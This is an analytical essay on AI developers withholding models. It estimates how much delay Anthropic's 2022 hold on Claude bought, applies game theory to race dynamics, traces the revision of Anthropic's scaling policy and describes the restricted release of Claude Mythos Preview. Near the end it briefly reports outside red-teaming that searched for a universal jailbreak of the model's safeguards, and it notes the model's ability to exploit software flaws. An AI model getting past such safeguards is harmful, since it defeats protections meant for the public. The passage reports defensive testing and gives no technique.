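The public gets a new ability as soon as one developer releases it. A developer that waits can therefore delay that moment only until somebody else releases something comparable:

time gained = date of the next developer's release − date when the waiting developer could have released

According to Perrigo, Anthropic finished training Claude in late August 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, so withholding Claude delayed public access to this kind of chatbot by about three months. Tom Brown's earliest date for a version of Claude, around the beginning of March, would make the delay nine months. Amodei's "few months" fits either date. Anthropic took another 65 days after ChatGPT's launch to release Claude publicly through Poe, but the extra wait achieved almost nothing because people already had a comparable chatbot.

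The same calculation works for other withheld systems:

| System | Earliest plausible release | Next comparable public system | Time gained, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | May 2021 (demonstration) or January 2022 (paper) | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 10 to 18 months |
| Anthropic's Claude | March to August 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 3 to 9 months |
| Google's Imagen | May 2022 | Stable Diffusion, 22 August 2022 | 3 months |
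| DeepMind's Sparrow | September 2022 | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | 10 weeks |

Judging by these dates, Google may have delayed public chatbots for longer than Anthropic did, although it never gave avoiding a race as a reason. But Anthropic could not have served a mass audience in August 2022, and LaMDA might have attracted as little lasting interest as Meta's BlenderBot 3. Withholding therefore probably delayed public chatbots by less than the dates suggest.

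The gains also cannot be added together, because each depended on the other developers waiting. If Google had opened a good version of LaMDA to everyone in September 2022, Anthropic's delay would have gained the public a few weeks at most.

Amodei was worried about the race that a chatbot might start, more than about the chatbot itself. Delaying the start of a race by three months does not delay everything that follows by three months, because developers keep working in the meantime. Suppose that AI progresses at a steady speed before the race and k times as fast once it has begun. Starting the race d months later then delays any more advanced system by

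d × (1 − 1/k) months

If a race doubles the speed of progress, delaying its start by three months postpones later systems by only six weeks, because developers working at their ordinary pace in those months still do what would have taken them six weeks in a race. Nobody has measured the actual speedup, but Amodei's "few months" describes the delay to the start of the race better than the delay to the dangerous systems he feared.

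### When rivals hear about a hidden model

Withholding a model can even speed up a race if rivals find out about it. If a rumour about Claude did hurry OpenAI into launching ChatGPT, the value of Anthropic's restraint depends on the alternative:

| What Anthropic might have done | When the public would probably have got a capable chatbot |
|---|---|
| Not built Claude, or kept it completely secret | January to March 2023, when OpenAI had planned to launch |
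| Withheld Claude while rumours spread (the actual course) | 30 November 2022 |
| Released Claude as soon as it was ready | Late August 2022 or somewhat later |

Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude gave the world about three months more time than an immediate release would have. The world might have had another one to four months if Anthropic had never built Claude.

Anthropic's defenders can fairly reply that OpenAI chose to launch ChatGPT, and that a rumour among competitors does much less to start a race than a product with millions of users. The launch drew in investors and the public, which no rumour about Claude had done. But withholding a model can be better than releasing it and still worse than not building it, so this defence doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have been training frontier models. Anthropic argued that it needed them for its safety research.

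Amodei also said in the podcast that "a couple of other companies" could already see how powerful the models were. OpenAI could, since it had finished training GPT-4 in August. It therefore learned little from the rumour about Claude about what was technically possible. But the rumour suggested that somebody else might launch first, which was probably more urgent news for a company with its own unreleased chatbot.

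### The price of waiting, and the use of the time

Perrigo wrote in 2024 that the decision to withhold Claude had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but he did not show how he reached this figure. He seems to assume that Claude could have had something like ChatGPT's success, but Anthropic lacked the servers for that. It is easier to show that Anthropic lost the consumer lead, because ChatGPT had tens of millions of users before Anthropic launched Claude under its own name.

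Anthropic grew despite the loss. Amodei's interviewer put the company's value in early 2026 at $380 billion to $400 billion and its revenue at $15 billion. Amodei described Anthropic as mainly serving other businesses, a market where a famous consumer chatbot matters less. It might have grown even faster if it had launched first, but there is no way to tell.

Google's clearest loss was Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who left and founded a competitor after executives refused to release their chatbot. The delays also kept useful tools from the public. Perrigo adds that ChatGPT made regulators aware of dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. Amodei testified about them to the US Senate in July 2023. If governments react only to products they can see, withholding a model delays both the danger and the government response to it.

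The delay was useful only if someone made use of the extra time. Anthropic continued its internal safety testing, published its Constitutional AI method in December 2022 and began to discuss limits on developing more powerful models. Outsiders cannot tell how much safer this work made Claude. Governments and other laboratories had little chance to use the time deliberately, because Anthropic is not known to have told them about the delay.

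### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

In his interview with Perrigo, Amodei compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two suspects are questioned separately and each can betray the other or stay silent. Each suspect does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both stay silent. Amodei thought the AI market worked like this, rewarding companies that took risks and punishing responsible ones.

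The table below applies the idea to two developers with unreleased chatbots. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters. Anthropic's result comes first and OpenAI's second. Higher numbers are better.

| | OpenAI waits | OpenAI releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Anthropic releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If OpenAI waits, Anthropic gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If OpenAI releases, Anthropic gets 1 by releasing and 0 by waiting. Releasing is better for Anthropic either way, and the same is true for OpenAI, so both release and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have had if both had waited.

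A company with these payoffs and a working product would have released Claude as soon as it could, but Anthropic did not even offer the public a limited service. If fear of a race was the reason, it must have preferred a world in which everyone waited to one in which it was first. Lowering the 4 for releasing alone to 2 describes that preference, and turns the problem into what game theorists call an assurance game. Waiting is now the better choice if the other side is likely enough to wait too. With p as the probability that OpenAI waits, Anthropic can expect 3p from waiting and 2p + (1 − p) from releasing, so it should wait if

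3p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p > 1/2

This fits Anthropic's behaviour better, since it waited while others did and released once OpenAI had. It also shows that restraint is fragile when there are many competitors. If each of six rivals independently has a 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all six wait is 0.9⁶ ≈ 53%, just enough to make waiting worthwhile. With seven rivals it drops to 48%, and the developer should release. A rumour that one rival is about to launch has the same effect.

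OpenAI may not have seen a dilemma. Sam Altman has said he wanted the public to meet the technology in stages. A developer who favors this approach will see early release as both profitable and responsible, and will not think that everyone would be better off waiting. Amodei's comparison therefore leaves out a disagreement about which course was safer. The comparison fits Google better, since it had an advertising business to protect and would probably have been content if nobody had launched a chatbot.

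### A signal that rivals could not read

Developers who would all prefer to wait need some way to convince one another that they will. In *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), a policy brief from CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner presented the withholding of Claude as a costly signal of this kind. They distinguish four ways to make a signal costly:

| Kind | How the sender pays | Example in AI |
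|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | By losing face if it breaks a public promise | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Building large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time, for as long as the commitment lasts | Continued checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of the money | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

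Imbrie and colleagues classed the delay of Claude as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible income for as long as it waited. They argued that the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible and helped promote responsible norms in the industry. They contrasted it with the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was praising a competitor of the company she helped oversee.

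The weakness of this reading is that a signal cannot reassure people who do not see it. OpenAI's staff were the most important audience at the time, but they reportedly heard only that Anthropic had a chatbot, not that it had chosen to wait, and took the news as a sign that a competing launch was near.

A public announcement that autumn might have avoided the misunderstanding, but Anthropic would have had to advertise Claude's abilities, which could also have encouraged rivals. Imbrie and colleagues recognised this kind of problem and advised senders to consider whether, how and through which channels to reveal a capability. Anthropic did not mention the delay until March 2023, after the race had started, and it became a useful signal only then, mainly to people concerned with AI safety.

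Restraint in one situation may also say little about the next. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They wrote about states, but two of the problems they describe apply to companies as well. One is that the temptation to break a commitment can grow enormously as the technology improves. A public promise reassures others only if

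cost of breaking the promise > gain from breaking it

and a cost that looks large today may look trivial later. The other problem is that an organisation's leaders and aims change. Anthropic had about 50 employees and no product when it withheld Claude. Its conduct then is weak evidence of what a company with billions in revenue would do.

Patell and Guest also discuss actions that would make restraint difficult or impossible to abandon later. Withholding a model is not one of them, because the developer can release it at any time.

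### The promise of 2023 and its revision

In September 2023, Anthropic set written conditions for its releases in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy's thresholds "if-then" commitments. If a model could help somebody make biological weapons, for example, the company had to apply stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In CSET's terms, the company had now publicly tied its hands, which it had not done in 2022.

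The policy had some success. Within months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. To meet its own requirements, Anthropic developed better filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and in May 2025 it applied the stricter safeguards to some of its models.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a looser one. Anthropic gave several reasons:

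- It was often unclear whether a model had reached a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which ruled out a confident claim that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave an ambiguous result, and such trials take so long that better models are available by the time they end.
- Governments had acted slowly and were paying more attention to competitiveness.
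- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model's weights from the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need government help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry, and wrote of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

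Anthropic still promised to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. A delay can achieve the most in these situations because no careless rival is about to release something similar.

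The new conditions would not have required Anthropic to withhold Claude in 2022. "Highly capable" in the policy means roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, which the first Claude could not do. Anthropic was also not clearly ahead, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 at about the same time. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions are met. A developer that wants to release a model could easily conclude that its lead is not clear enough to require withholding it.

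The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that nobody should rely on any laboratory's safety commitments. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critic recalled that Anthropic's employees had said they would revise the policy as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies doing the same.

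That criticism is persuasive about what the old policy promised, but it does not show that keeping the promise would have made the world safer. A pause by one company gains little if its rivals are close behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow AI development alone, without regulation. But Anthropic knew about competition long before 2026. It had seen in 2022 how quickly a rival could cancel out a delay, and it still made the stronger promise a year later.

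### Claude Mythos Preview

On the day the looser policy took effect, Anthropic's staff began to use an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a detailed report on the model, announced that the company would not make it generally available, largely because of these hacking skills. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did.

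A footnote in the report states that the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. Anthropic was thus still willing to withhold a model after loosening its rules, but it did so by its own judgement, as in 2022. Much else had changed:

| | Claude in 2022 | Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | None known at the time | Public, with a long report on tests and risks |
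| Main reason | Several, all given later | Hacking ability, stated at the time |
| Outside access | A few invited testers | Organisations that maintain important software |
| Use of the time | Internal testing | Repairing software and developing safeguards |
| Comparable public model | ChatGPT, after about 3 months | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, within 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's own public release | About 5 to 7 months after training ended | 9 weeks after the announcement |

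Secrecy was no more reliable than before. Fortune had already revealed the model's existence in March after a data leak, according to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026). But this time Anthropic soon explained what it had built and why it was restricting access, so competitors had less reason to guess.

The delay was short. On 13 May, the security expert Schneier (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that Britain's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 and Mythos comparable. GPT-5.5 was generally available, so a competitor had ended most of the benefit of waiting, as in 2022. But the flaws that defenders had repaired in those weeks stayed repaired. In 2022, Anthropic had no similar way to turn a short delay into lasting protection for other people.

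On 9 June, Anthropic publicly released a version with safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that separate AI systems detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though some of the blocked requests were harmless. Vetted partners could use Mythos 5, the same model without some of the restrictions.

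Anthropic had invited outsiders to search for a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results are better evidence of what the delay achieved than anything Anthropic published about the first Claude. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the company kept the same division between a public model and a restricted one when it upgraded both in September.

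In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus described a marketing routine of "scare, hype, release" and traced it back to 2019, when OpenAI first held back the larger versions of GPT-2. Amodei, his sister Daniela and Clark co-wrote OpenAI's announcement. Marcus also pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings about Mythos. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5.

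Anthropic gained from the attention, but the sequence alone does not show that it invented the danger. In April, it had said it hoped to release models of this class once it had better safeguards, so a June release fit that plan. Willison, an independent software developer with no access to the restricted model, found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is more awkward for Anthropic, because either OpenAI had released something dangerous or safeguards could already make such a model acceptable for general use.

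The US government also intervened, which it is not known to have done in 2022. On 12 June it barred people who were not US nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a day later Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order at the end of the month, and Fable 5 was available again by 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). OpenAI at first limited its next models, the GPT-5.6 series, to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request.

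The main weakness of a single company withholding a model is that the next developer does not have to wait. A government can avoid this by restraining several developers at once, but the US measures did not bind developers in other countries. Chatham House argued that restrictions on valuable technology do not fully stop it from spreading, and that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the cooperation needed in a crisis. It also noted that restricting a finished model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.
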